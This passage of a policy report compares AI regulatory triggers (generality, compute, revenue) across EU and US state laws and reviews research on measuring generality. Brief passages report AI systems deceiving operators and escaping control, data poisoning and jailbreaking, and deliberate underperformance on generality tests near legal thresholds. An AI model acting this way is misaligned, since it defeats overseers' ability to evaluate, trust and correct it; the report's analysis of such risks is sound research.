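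They argue that much of the danger comes from how a company behaves, and that rules about individual models miss it. A company might let a foreign government steal a powerful training method, or fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its security. It might own a capable agent that lacks dangerous biological knowledge and a weaker model that has it, and the two could be dangerous together. Dozens of small models working together might be as dangerous as one large model, even though none crosses a compute threshold.

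They draw an analogy with banking. A drug maker's actions don't usually make a drug riskier after it leaves the factory, so regulators can concentrate on the product. But a bank can make a safe financial product risky overnight by failing to manage its own processes, so much of the regulation applies to the bank.

With a company-based rule, legislators also avoid deciding when a model is new. Developers constantly retrain, combine and adjust their models, so a law that requires a disclosure for each new one must specify which changes make a model new. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that a covered company could instead report at regular intervals on major new capabilities in anything it is training, storing or deploying. They add that leading companies change more slowly than leading models, so legislators would need to update a company-based definition less often.

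They consider two alternatives and find problems with both. If discovering a dangerous capability triggered the duties, developers would have a reason not to look for one. Rules based on use can apply very widely. For example, HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill, could plausibly have required a business to write an impact assessment for advertising a job on social media, because an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement.

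The sample rule still depends on generality because it counts research spending only if it goes toward models meant to perform "a wide range of intellectual tasks" across multiple domains. It would not cover a company that spent $2 billion on weather models. Somebody would have to sort a company's research budget into general and narrow projects, which could be as hard as classifying the models.

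The state laws are a compromise between regulating models and regulating companies. A company falls under them because of a model it develops, but many of the duties concern the company's conduct. Ball and Ramakrishnan think such a hybrid could be a sensible intermediate step.

The California Report on Frontier AI Policy, which influenced SB 53, sorts thresholds into four groups. They can measure the developer (by headcount, for example), the cost of making the model (by training compute), the model itself (by benchmark results) or its impact (by the number of commercial users). The report prefers compute among the cost measures but recommends combining it with other measures. SB 53 combines it with revenue, although the report advises against generic measures of company size. Because the law also requires compute, a supermarket chain with huge revenue and no frontier model has no duties,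 which meets part of the report's objection. But the revenue threshold can still miss an organisation like DeepSeek, which can build an influential model without being large.

### Objections to the size test

Revenue doesn't measure what a company's models can do. Defenders of the state laws can reply that compute already does that, and that revenue only identifies the companies that can afford a safety framework and an audit. But some companies with little revenue could easily afford both. Suppose a start-up raises $3 billion from investors, spends $2 billion on a frontier model in one calendar year and sells nothing. It would not count as a large frontier developer in any of the three states, but Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending test would cover it. A state could fix this by covering frontier developers that exceed either a revenue or a spending threshold.

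A more serious objection is that a small firm with a dangerous model trained on less than 10²⁶ FLOP has no duties. The California legislature acknowledges in SB 53 that models from smaller companies may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and may require further legislation. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they have no very good answer if the ability to help build biological weapons spreads to models well behind the frontier. They write that strict limits on who may possess such models would threaten personal liberty and might fail without international cooperation. They favour heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure. They also reply that the most powerful systems would still pose distinctive risks and need their own rules, which is a good reason to regulate the leading companies but leaves the small firm unregulated.

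Companies might also try to stay below the threshold by dividing revenue or research spending among several legal entities. The state laws prevent the simplest version of this by adding up the revenue of all affiliates, meaning companies under common control. Ball and Ramakrishnan point to similar tests in banking and labour law, and they expect evasion to be obvious among so few firms. A developer that depends on a much larger company for money and chips, but is not under its legal control, is a harder case because the backer's revenue does not count. New York and Illinois require privately held developers to disclose anyone who owns 5 percent or more, but only once the developer counts as large. Extending that duty to every frontier developer would make such arrangements easier to spot.

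### EU and American triggers compared

| Rule | Part played by breadth | Training compute (FLOP) | Developer's size | Applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose model | Defines the category | Above 10²³ suggests generality | Not a condition | Since August 2025 |
| EU, systemic risk | Model must be general-purpose | Above 10²⁵ creates a presumption | Not a condition | Since August 2025 |
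| Executive Order 14110 | Covered "foundation models" | Above 10²⁶ | Not a condition | October 2023 to January 2025 |
| California SB 53 | Model must be "designed for generality" | Above 10²⁶ | Revenue above $500 million adds duties | Since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Same as California | Above 10²⁶ | Same as California | From January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same as California | Above 10²⁶ | Same as California | From January 2027; framework and audits from January 2028 |

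## Theoretical arguments for and against treating breadth as a danger

The laws described so far use breadth mainly to define which models they cover. Researchers have given several reasons to think that breadth also makes a model more dangerous, but these reasons apply to different risks, and some are actually about something other than breadth.

### Breadth as one property among several

A system can be broad without being good at anything, so scales of generality usually rate skill separately. *Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) presents a Google DeepMind framework for classifying progress toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that can do most of what humans can do. It classes a system as narrow if the system handles a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, and as general if it handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including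 learning new skills. It also rates performance. The lowest AI level, "emerging", is about as good as an unskilled person. Above it are "competent", "expert" and "virtuoso", at the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults, and then "superhuman". A general system gets the level it reaches on most tasks. The paper rates AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as superhuman but narrow, and the ChatGPT of 2023 as general but only emerging.

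In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) argue that generality comes in degrees and replace the two categories with six levels. G.0 means no ability at all. A G.1 agent has mastered one task, such as a single game, and a G.2 agent has mastered a family of related tasks, such as board games. A G.3 agent works across domains that need different abilities. A G.4 agent covers most domains of human thought, and a G.5 agent covers all of them.

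They rate agents on three other properties. Autonomy is the capacity to act without outside direction. Efficacy is the power to change the environment, which counts for more in the physical world than in a simulation. Goal complexity is the ability to handle goals with many parts. Each scale runs from 0 to 5.

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (plays Go) | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
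| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

The Waymo car is narrower than ChatGPT-3.5 but has twice the efficacy score, because it moves through real streets while the chatbot affects the world only through its users. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel link efficacy to the level of risk and generality mostly to how far the risk extends, since a specialised agent may cause serious trouble in its own field but is unlikely to disrupt many sectors. If they are right, generality is more useful to a regulator for deciding which authorities should be involved than for estimating how much harm to expect.

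### Unplanned uses and unforeseen abilities

A system with no single intended purpose is hard to test for safety. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) concludes that nobody can feasibly evaluate all the uses of a general-purpose system in advance. *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2022), written for users of a US government risk framework, says that such systems can also have emergent properties that bring unexpected risks.

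*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025), an essay that calls for a halt to the most powerful general AI, explains why a broad model should produce more surprises than a narrow one. A chess program may make moves that no human could predict, but it will only play chess. GPT-4's developers trained it to generate text. Because the training text contained the results of many different tasks, the model had to learn something about each task to predict the text well. Its developers therefore couldn't fully foresee what kinds of tasks it would be able to do.

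This is partly true by definition, because Aguirre also defines narrow AI as AI with a predictable scope. If a protein model had an unexpected use in weapons design, he could say it had never been narrow. If narrow AI were defined only by how few tasks it does, a narrow model could still surprise its makers, though probably less often.

Another reply is that a developer doesn't have to foresee every use, only test for the few abilities that could cause a disaster. This works for familiar dangers such as biological weapons, but developers can't test for dangers they haven't imagined, and a broad model has more areas where those could arise.

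### One flaw in many products

Barrett and colleagues also worry about correlated failures. If hospitals, banks and power companies all build on one model, a single weakness could cause trouble in all of them at once.

But this risk depends more on reach than on breadth. In *A case for specialisation in non-human entities*, El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine (2025) present SHA-256, a function that computes a short fingerprint of a piece of data, as a success for specialisation, because its single task has let experts study it thoroughly for decades. Yet virtually all complex modern software relies on it, so a serious flaw in it would spread further than a flaw in most language models. Breadth therefore makes flaws harder to find, but how far they spread depends on reach. Breadth and reach often go together, since a general model suits more products.

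### Carrying out a whole plan

A harmful project usually takes several kinds of work, and a system with many skills might do all of them. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note that an agent that is general and can handle complex goals can do more sophisticated work and may replace human labour. Such an agent could also replace the accomplices a criminal would otherwise have to recruit.

Suppose a project needs *k* different steps and a system succeeds at them with probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, ..., *pₖ*. If the steps are independent and the system gets one try at each, its chance of completing the project alone is

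*P* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × ... × *pₖ*

The example below uses invented numbers for a project with four easier steps and one very hard one. In the last column, a human expert does the four easier steps, with a 90 percent chance of success at each, and the system does only the hard step.

| Invented model | Each easier step | Hardest step | Working alone | With the expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 70% | 30% | 7% | 20% |
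| Narrow | 5% | 90% | 0.0006% | 59% |

The broad model alone has a 0.7⁴ × 0.3 ≈ 0.07 chance of completing the project. The narrow model is three times as good at the hardest step, but it is so weak at the other four that it almost never succeeds alone (0.05⁴ × 0.9 ≈ 0.000006). In the expert's hands, however, the narrow model adds far more danger than the broad one. The expert has a 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66 chance of completing the other four steps with either model, so only the model's skill at the hardest step matters. The chance of success is 0.66 × 0.3 ≈ 0.20 with the broad model and 0.66 × 0.9 ≈ 0.59 with the narrow one. If the expert had no AI and a 2 percent chance at the hardest step, the project would succeed about 1 percent of the time.

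Allowing several attempts favours breadth. If each model can recognise its own failures and try every step up to three times, the broad model's chance of succeeding alone rises to 59 percent, while the narrow model's is still only 0.04 percent. The steps of a real project are also not independent, since a model that misunderstands the project may fail at all of them.

The two models can also work together. If the broad model does the easier steps and calls on the narrow one for the hardest, the chance of success is 0.7⁴ × 0.9 ≈ 22 percent, three times the broad model's chance alone. A regulator who assesses models one at a time would miss this increase. Ball and Ramakrishnan have a similar worry about a capable agent and a weaker model with biological knowledge.

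Breadth helps a model carry out the plan only where the plan requires it. The ability to write sonnets, for example, would not help, and a model trained on exactly these five steps could do the whole project while counting as narrow under most definitions.

### Breadth combined with autonomy

Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot stop it. A system would probably need a range of skills to do this, such as noticing when people are watching it, planning ahead, and gaining access to computers. Morris and colleagues suggest that an AI able to outperform its operators across a broad range of tasks might deceive them in pursuit of a badly specified goal. They expect such extreme risks mostly from general systems at the virtuoso and superhuman levels. They think the risks of general systems below the expert level, and of narrow systems at every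 level, come more from how people use them.

Aguirre argues that the most acute risks come from systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. He uses "intelligence" to mean performance at the level of human experts. He proposes stricter rules for systems that have more of these properties.

| Tier | Trigger | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Weak in all three properties | Nothing | Nothing |
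| RT-1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Depends on risk and use |
| RT-2 | Strong in two | Register with a national authority | Approved safety case and independent audits |
| RT-3 | Strong in all three | Get a safety and security plan approved | Safety case that guarantees bounded risk, plus safeguards such as a permanent kill switch |
| RT-4 | Also exceeds 10²⁷ FLOP in training or 10²⁰ FLOP per second in use | Prohibited | Prohibited |

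A safety case is a documented argument that a system is safe enough. An international agreement could lift the RT-4 ban. Aguirre rated AlphaFold as strong only in intelligence and GPT-4 as strong only in generality, which puts both in RT-1. Today's leading agents are probably strong in all three properties, which would put them in RT-3 or RT-4.

He would also hold developers of systems with all three properties strictly liable, which means liable for harm even without fault. A developer could return to ordinary liability by showing its system is weak, narrow or passive, but an agency or accredited auditor would have to approve the evidence. This would make a false claim of narrowness harder to sustain than under the EU rules, where providers classify their own models.

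If autonomy is the main problem, though, a regulator could restrict autonomy without restricting breadth. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) treats autonomy as a design decision that need not follow from capability. A developer can use the same model to build one agent that waits for the user's approval and another that the user can only watch. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) concludes that as agents become more autonomous, the risk of losing control rises, as do risks to privacy and security.

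Aguirre responds that the properties are hard to separate. He suspects it may be difficult to build a very general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous, so his definition of strong autonomy includes systems that people "can easily" adapt to act alone. A capable general model could therefore move from RT-2 to RT-3 when an outsider writes better agent software for it, without any change to the model.

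Some breadth may also make autonomy safer. Morris and colleagues think highly autonomous systems may work well only if they have skills such as knowing when to ask a human for help. A system without these skills may be less able to escape control but more likely to blunder.

The likelihood of loss of control is uncertain. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), an October review, finds such scenarios only weakly plausible but recommends continued monitoring of the abilities that would make them possible. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, capabilities may interact in ways that researchers do not yet understand well, so it would be hard to tell when a model had crossed a danger threshold even if everyone agreed on one. Breadth therefore has some value as a warning sign, because the number of possible interactions grows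 faster than the number of abilities. Ten relevant abilities make 45 pairs to test, and a hundred make 4,950.

### The case for specialised systems

El-Mhamdi and colleagues argue that developers should prefer specialised systems. They object that the EU AI Act restricts some specialised models more than general ones, which they compare to giving a family doctor more freedom than an ophthalmologist to operate on eyes. The comparison is a little unfair, because the Act's high-risk duties depend on how a model is used, not on how specialised it is.

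Their security argument is better. Developers usually make a model general by training a very large network on data from all over the web, where harmful or private material is hard to find and remove. More parameters also make it easier for attackers to corrupt the training without detection. Longer inputs give users more room for jailbreaking, which is getting a model to ignore its safeguards. These weaknesses come from size, mixed data and long inputs rather than from breadth itself. A large weather model could share some of them, but a general language model tends to have them all.

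They recommend instead building complex systems from specialised modules, each with only the access it needs. A translation module, for example, needs no access to the internet or files, so an attacker who takes it over can do only limited damage. They admit that a module with little access can still be dangerous if nothing checks its output, as when a model that answers email spreads a worm.

Narrow modules can together form a very general system. Aguirre supports such systems as long as humans can monitor how the parts interact. But a developer could assemble broad abilities this way without training a single broad model, so a regulator would have to assess the complete system.

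### Weak generalists and strong specialists

A system can be general without being competent. If a broad but unreliable system has a 70 percent chance of success at each step of a 20-step plan, it would complete the plan about once in 1,250 attempts on average. At 95 percent per step, a system with the same breadth would complete it more than a third of the time. Aguirre himself lists small language models among the least problematic kinds of AI.

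A weak generalist can still do harm. People may trust it with work that it does badly, and a low overall rating doesn't rule out skill at the one task a regulator fears. Morris and colleagues expect a general system at the "emerging" level to be competent or even expert at some tasks.

The opposite objection is that specialized systems can be dangerous too. Aguirre's general rule would put a narrow, passive expert virology system in RT-1, where it would need no permission or registration before training, but he concedes in a note that it should probably be in a higher tier. Barrett and colleagues likewise warn that systems other than future multi-purpose ones could cause large-scale harm.

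One argument against treating breadth as a danger is that the best system at any dangerous task will be a specialist. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) points out that a system with limited resources can do better at a few tasks than at many. It cites the "No Free Lunch" theorem, which holds that no single learning method works best for every problem. But the theorem covers all conceivable problems, and the ones people care about have a lot in common. El-Mhamdi and colleagues favour specialisation, but they cite a statistical result that favours generalists, Stein's paradox, in which estimating three or more quantities together can give a lower total error than estimating each separately. Neither result settles whether a specialist or a generalist will be better at, say, designing a virus.

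### How many tasks is that?

A regulator who wants to limit breadth has to count tasks, and the count depends on how finely the regulator divides them. El-Mhamdi and colleagues give the example of a language model that translates posts on social media. One could describe its use as social media, as translation, or as predicting the next word, and the model looks narrower with each description.

Their own solution is to count the tasks that outside users can ask a system to perform, using the list of functions it offers to other software. They admit that this is not fully rigorous. A powerful language model might offer a single function that takes text and returns text, and a simple count would classify it as one of the most specialised products on the market.

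Experts disagree about real systems as well. The European Commission normally counts models that turn text into images as general-purpose, but Morris and colleagues class them as narrow, and Aguirre does not consider them strongly general. Aguirre does consider MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns board games and video games, strongly general, though it would probably reach only G.2 on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) extends "general-purpose" to AI that performs many distinct tasks within one field, such as structural biology, so a biology model that most people would call narrow could count as general-purpose.

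Morris and colleagues accept that they have not settled which tasks should count or how many a system must master. They argue that a benchmark can still be useful if testers keep adding new tasks, because a system that passes most of them will eventually fail only at tasks too unusual to matter. Such a benchmark may be good enough to separate a chatbot from a chess program, but it is less helpful for an image generator or a broad biology model, where a company's legal duties could depend on whether the system counts as general.

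### Which risks depend on breadth

Breadth matters most when no human expert is available to supply the skills a model lacks. An agent working for an unskilled criminal, or against its own operators, must be competent at everything its plan requires. Breadth also makes a model harder to test thoroughly, whatever its level of skill.

How much a model helps an expert who is stuck on one step depends on its skill at that step. How far a flaw spreads depends on the model's reach, and direct physical damage depends on what the system controls. For these risks generality can only be a proxy, and it is useful only if broad models also tend to have the dangerous skill or the reach. A regulator who mainly fears trained scientists building weapons should therefore test both narrow and broad models for the specific skill. A regulator who mainly fears autonomous agents has good reason to look at breadth,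 but only together with competence and autonomy.

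## Attempts to measure generality

The EU AI Act attaches duties to "significant generality" but gives no way to measure it. Researchers have proposed several measures, including one developed for the European Commission's research service. Researchers can now measure a language model's abilities fairly well, but the scores mostly reflect how good the model is rather than the breadth of its abilities.

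### Four signs of a general system

While the Act was still a draft, *Operationalising the Definition of General Purpose AI Systems* (Uuk, Gutierrez and Tamkin, June 2023) compared four ways to tell a general-purpose system from one with a fixed purpose. Companies needed guidance. In a survey of EU start-ups cited in the paper, 45 percent believed their systems were general-purpose under the draft definition, and another 13 percent weren't sure.

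The simplest approach is to count tasks. An official body would publish a list, and any system that could do, say, ten of its tasks would count as general. But the result depends heavily on the list. O\*NET, a database of occupations, contains 19,500 task statements, which it also groups into about 300 broader activities. BIG-bench, a collection of tests for language models, has 213 tasks. O\*NET lists "recommending" economic policies and "advising" on them separately, so a system could approach the threshold by doing much the same thing under several names. Someone would also have to keep adding new tasks.

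Counting tasks also doesn't measure how well a system performs them. A basic autocomplete program can in principle write a complex report, though badly. Regulators could therefore measure performance, but they would have to choose a benchmark and a passing score for every task. Many benchmarks go unused, and some are misleading measures of what they are meant to test.

Another sign of generality is adaptability, meaning how easily a system takes on a new task from instructions or a few examples. The game AI Dungeon used GPT-3 for fantasy role-playing, but players found prompts that let them use GPT-3's other abilities. Nobody could repurpose a face-recognition system like that. However, some systems without a fixed purpose can't adapt this way either, and a model that already does most things may not need to.

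The last approach looks for emergence, which occurs when a larger model gains an ability that smaller models of the same design lack. Emergence is a good sign of generality, but developers can't reliably predict it, and its absence is only weak evidence that a model isn't general. Nearly all known examples in 2023 came from large language models.

Uuk and colleagues suggest that a system should count as general-purpose if it passes an agreed threshold on any one of the four tests. A developer could then avoid the classification only by falling short on all four, but an error in any one test would be enough to misclassify a narrow system as general-purpose. They leave the thresholds for the EU to set.

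### Separating generality from ability

An average test score can't distinguish a system that does many easy tasks from one that does a few hard tasks. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021) ranks tasks by difficulty to solve this problem. In the paper's terms, an agent is fully general if it can do every task up to some level of difficulty and none above it. Its capability is roughly that level.

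Suppose there are ten tasks, ranked from easiest to hardest. One agent solves the five easiest and another solves a scattered five, so both score 50 percent. To apply the metric, let each task take up one unit of the difficulty scale, so that task 1 runs from 0 to 1, with its midpoint at 0.5. Then:

- capability Ψ is the number of tasks solved (in general, the area under the curve of success against difficulty)
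- *M* is the sum of the midpoints of the solved tasks
- spread *S* = √(2*M* − Ψ²)
- generality Γ = 1/*S*

| Tasks solved | Ψ | *M* | *S* | Γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 5 | 12.5 | 0 | Infinite |
| 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 | 5 | 22.5 | 4.5 | 0.22 |
| 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 | 5 | 37.5 | 7.1 | 0.14 |

For the scattered agent, 2 × 22.5 − 25 = 20, and the square root of 20 is about 4.5. The agent in the last row solves only the hardest tasks, which gives it the lowest generality possible for its capability. A general agent is also more predictable. If the first agent can do task 5, it can also do task 3, but nobody could infer from the scattered agent's success at task 9 that it would fail at task 8 or task 2.

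Hernández-Orallo and colleagues applied the metric to people, animals and machines. In one test, 48 people and 12 computer programs worked on series of letters. Two programs built around arithmetic progressions did very well overall but were less general than most of the people, because they solved hard series that fitted their pattern and failed easy ones that didn't. The more capable agents were clearly less general in only one of 13 such comparisons, so high ability does not seem to require specialisation.

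The metric has problems as a legal test. An agent that can do only task 1 also has infinite generality (Ψ = 1, *M* = 0.5, *S* = 0), so a law would have to set a minimum capability too. A chess program could look perfectly general if the ten tasks were all chess puzzles. The result also depends on how one measures difficulty. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues compared 419 programs that sort iris flowers into species. By one measure the most general program was a type of decision tree, and by another it was a support vector machine, a quite different kind of algorithm. A company could reasonably object if its legal status depended on that choice.

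### A test designed for the AI Act

*A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (2025) sets out a test for whether a model meets the Act's definition of a general-purpose model. Two of the researchers behind the 2021 metric helped to write it. Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues prepared the study for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, but it is an external study and does not represent the Commission's position.

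The tester first specifies what to test, including any tools, since a model can do more with a calculator or web search than without them. The tester then excludes any model that can't take instructions for flexible tasks.

The remaining models face tests in four cognitive domains:

- attention and search
- comprehension and expression
- conceptualisation, learning and abstraction
- quantitative and logical reasoning

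Burden and colleagues took these from a list of 14 abilities inspired by a theory of human intelligence. They left out planning, social understanding and physical movement, among others, and accept that a different selection could be defensible. The choice of abilities can determine how general a system appears. For example, another generality score, in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), gives half its weight to sensorimotor ability, so a language model with perfect cognitive scores but no way to sense or move would get only 0.5 out of 1.

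The questions come from ADeLe (annotated demand levels), a method that Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) introduced in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. They collected 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks and had GPT-4o rate how much each question demands on 18 scales, which run from 0 to "5 or more". For example, one question asks where Sally will look for a marble that someone moved while she was away. It might demand level 4 in understanding other minds but level 0 in quantitative reasoning. Five people rated a sample of the questions and agreed on a level for each. GPT-4o's ratings matched theirs, averaging 0.86 on an index where 0.7 counts as good agreement.

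To measure one ability, the tester plots the model's success rate at each demand level and fits a curve, using only questions on which no other demand is higher. Success falls as the demand rises, and the model's ability is the level at which the curve reaches 50 percent. For instance, Meta's Llama-3.1-405B answered 62 percent of about 3,800 natural science questions correctly, and its curve reached 50 percent at level 4.3. If the tester repeated the hardest questions 500 times, the model's accuracy would fall below 40 percent, but its ability would still be 4.3. The measure therefore depends much less on how many hard questions the test contains than a benchmark average does.

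The ratings also help predict which questions a model will answer correctly. Given one question that a model got right and one that it got wrong, a predictor based on the ratings could tell which was which about 84 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. On benchmarks the predictor had not seen, the figure was 75 percent. This is good evidence that the scales measure something real about the models.

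Finally, the tester combines the four domain scores, either by averaging them or by setting a pass mark for each domain and requiring a certain number of passes. Burden and colleagues leave the threshold to the authorities.

### Which models would pass

The framework was tested on 15 models. The DeepSeek models in the table are small models that DeepSeek distilled from R1, its large reasoning model. The harmonic mean is an average that penalises a low score in any one domain.

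| Model | Parameters | Arithmetic mean | Harmonic mean | Highest threshold passed (of 3.5, 4.0, 4.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | Not given | 5.33 | 5.19 | 4.5 |
| OpenAI o1-mini | Not given | 4.44 | 4.40 | 4.0 |
| DeepSeek distilled | 32 billion | 4.40 | 4.34 | 4.0 |
| DeepSeek distilled | 14 billion | 4.13 | 4.09 | 4.0 |
| GPT-4o | Not given | 3.90 | 3.84 | 3.5 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 405 billion | 3.73 | 3.70 | 3.5 |
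| DeepSeek distilled | 7 billion | 3.68 | 3.64 | 3.5 |
| Llama-3.2-90B | 90 billion | 3.63 | 3.58 | 3.5 |
| DeepSeek distilled | 1.5 billion | 2.85 | 2.81 | None |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 11 billion | 2.63 | 2.60 | None |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3 billion | 2.35 | 2.32 | None |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Not given | 2.30 | 2.26 | None |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1 billion | 1.61 | 1.56 | None |
| Davinci-002 | 175 billion | 0.90 | 0.77 | None |
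| Babbage-002 | 1.3 billion | 0.57 | 0.43 | None |

Eight models pass at a threshold of 3.5, four at 4.0 and only o1 at 4.5. Burden and colleagues write that 4.0 seems to capture the models that people intuitively consider general-purpose, such as GPT-4o. But GPT-4o scores 3.90 in their table, and its other averages are lower, so it would fail. A threshold of 3.75 would admit GPT-4o but exclude Llama-3.1-405B by 0.02, and it's hard to believe that only one of these chat models is general.

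The results also conflict with the billion-parameter guideline in Recital 98 of the Act. All 11 models in the table with a known size have at least a billion parameters, but only two of them would pass at a threshold of 4.0. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a close relative of the model behind the original ChatGPT, would fail even at 3.0, the lowest threshold that Burden and colleagues considered for their main experiment.

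It is unclear what a score of 4.0 means in human terms. Burden and colleagues propose calibrating the scales so that one person in ten can answer a question at level 1, one in a hundred at level 2, and so on. If the current levels matched that calibration, a threshold of 4.0 would require a model to succeed half the time on questions that one person in 10,000 can answer, which is a very strict reading of the Act's word "competently". Checking the top of the scale directly would require testing around 100,000 people, so Burden and colleagues suggest testing people on easier questions and extrapolating.

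Strong models' scores are also uncertain because Zhou and colleagues had too few very hard questions. The best models still answered many level 5 questions correctly, and to fit the curves, the researchers assumed that success falls to zero at level 20. o1's score of 5.33, for example, depends partly on that assumption. Testing newer models would require harder questions.

### Breadth or level?

The choice of average doesn't change which models pass at 3.5, 4.0 or 4.5. Burden and colleagues conclude that the simple arithmetic mean is good enough. But the same result suggests that the score is a weak measure of breadth.

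An invented model that scores 5 in three domains and 1 in the fourth has an arithmetic mean of 4.0 but a harmonic mean of only 2.5. The real models have no such gap because each is about equally good in all four domains. A general factor, meaning a single dimension behind most of the differences in test scores, could explain this. The score mostly ranks models by overall ability, since o1 and Llama-3.2-1B are about equally balanced (the harmonic mean is 97 percent of the arithmetic mean for both) but o1's score is more than three times as high.

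Researchers disagree about whether a measure of generality should include level of performance. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) points out that Morris and colleagues grade general systems by performance, while Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade them by range. The framework is closer to Morris and colleagues' approach. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) uses generality to mean only the range of tasks, and a general-purpose model need not be among the most capable. Under the Act, a general-purpose model must be both general and competent, so a test for one should include some minimum level of performance. But a threshold that only the strongest models of 2024 could pass overlaps with the Act's upper tier, which already covers the most advanced models.

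The four domains may also be too similar to show breadth. In the *Nature* version of the ADeLe study, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) found that questions demanding more abstraction also tend to demand more logical reasoning. They caution that this may reflect their choice of benchmarks. Still, a model that reasons well is likely to do well in both domains, so passing both is weaker evidence of breadth than passing two less related domains.

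The framework also leaves out knowledge, which ADeLe measures on five separate scales. This helps explain why the distilled model, with 14 billion parameters, outscores Llama-3.1-405B, which is 29 times its size. Zhou and colleagues found that knowledge scores depend mainly on a model's size, while reasoning scores rise when a model works through a problem step by step before answering. Of these two models, only the distilled one does this. A lawyer or doctor who asked both about obscure facts might well find Llama the broader model.

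### How specialists would fare

A model specialized in coding would probably pass if it could follow ordinary instructions, because programming requires close reading, abstraction and logic, which are most of what the framework tests. o1-mini, whose main strengths were mathematics and coding, has the second-highest score in the table. The tests would not show whether such a model was poor at history or medicine.

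A specialist biology model's result would depend on how people communicate with it. A language model with extra training in virology would keep most of its reading and reasoning ability and could pass, but its knowledge of viruses would not raise its score. A model that takes in and produces only protein sequences would probably fail before testing began, because it can't take instructions for flexible tasks. That result fits the Act, which does not treat such a model as general-purpose, but it does not show whether the model is dangerous.

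Image generators are harder to classify. Burden and colleagues say testers should adapt the questions to each model's inputs and outputs. But the first version of ADeLe consists entirely of text, so someone would have to write new questions, and it isn't obvious how a picture could demonstrate logical reasoning.

For these reasons the framework is not ready to be a trigger on its own. It could still provide evidence when the Commission's compute test gives a doubtful answer, as it does for the language model with 3.8 billion parameters that falls just below 10²³ FLOP. A regulator could compare such a model's ability profile with those of models that everyone accepts as general. Like any capability test, the comparison works only for finished models.

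### When a modified model counts as new

The same four researchers wrote a companion study for the Joint Research Centre on when a modified model should count as a new one. The Commission's one-third rule for modified models is based only on the compute used for the modification. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025) proposes measuring how much the model's behaviour has changed.

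Their preferred method is to test the model in the four domains before and after the modification and add up the sizes of the changes, whether gains or losses. Suppose a model scores 4.0 in every domain. A company's extra training raises its reasoning score to 4.6 and lowers its comprehension score to 3.8, so the total change is 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8. If another round of training changes only the reasoning score, raising it to 4.9, the total change from the original is 1.1. Splitting a large modification into small steps therefore doesn't hide it, as long as the regulator compares each result with the original model.

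The alternative is to compare the two models' answers to the same multiple-choice questions, including the probability each model assigned to every option. The result ranges from −1 to 1, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than two independent models of the same accuracy would have. This method can detect changes that the domain scores miss, since two models with identical scores may get different questions right. But its result depends much more on which questions the tester chooses than the domain scores do.

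Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer domain scores because the Act concerns models that do a wide range of tasks. These scores may be the wrong choice for assessing danger, because a company could train a model to give expert help with biological weapons without much change in its general reading or reasoning, and the model would then not count as new. They recognise that such training could change a model's risk, but set this aside.

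They also leave a model's propensities, meaning how it tends to behave rather than what it can do, to future work. Training that removes a model's refusals would change its propensities but might not change any of its domain scores. Researchers have begun to measure propensities, for example in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), which also uses ADeLe's ratings to help predict when a model will fail.

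Testing every modified model would be moderately burdensome, so Pacchiardi and colleagues consider proxies that are easier to measure, such as compute, cost and the amount of data. They note that removing skills from a model is much easier than adding them, and that some training methods achieve more than others with the same compute. A fixed rule such as the Commission's one-third compute threshold can therefore correspond to very different changes in behaviour. They suggest that regulators apply the most common modification methods in varying amounts, measure how behaviour changes, and adopt a proxy only if it predicts those changes.

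They also doubt that a developer can predict how much later training will change a model, and they know of no technique for doing so. This undermines the one-third rule's assumption that the original provider can foresee the effects of smaller modifications.

### Deliberate underperformance near the threshold

A generality test gives a company near the threshold a reason to want a low score, whereas developers usually want high test scores. Uuk and colleagues warned in 2023 that developers might deliberately fail such tests. Burden and colleagues admit that small changes near the threshold are hard to deal with and that companies might exploit them.

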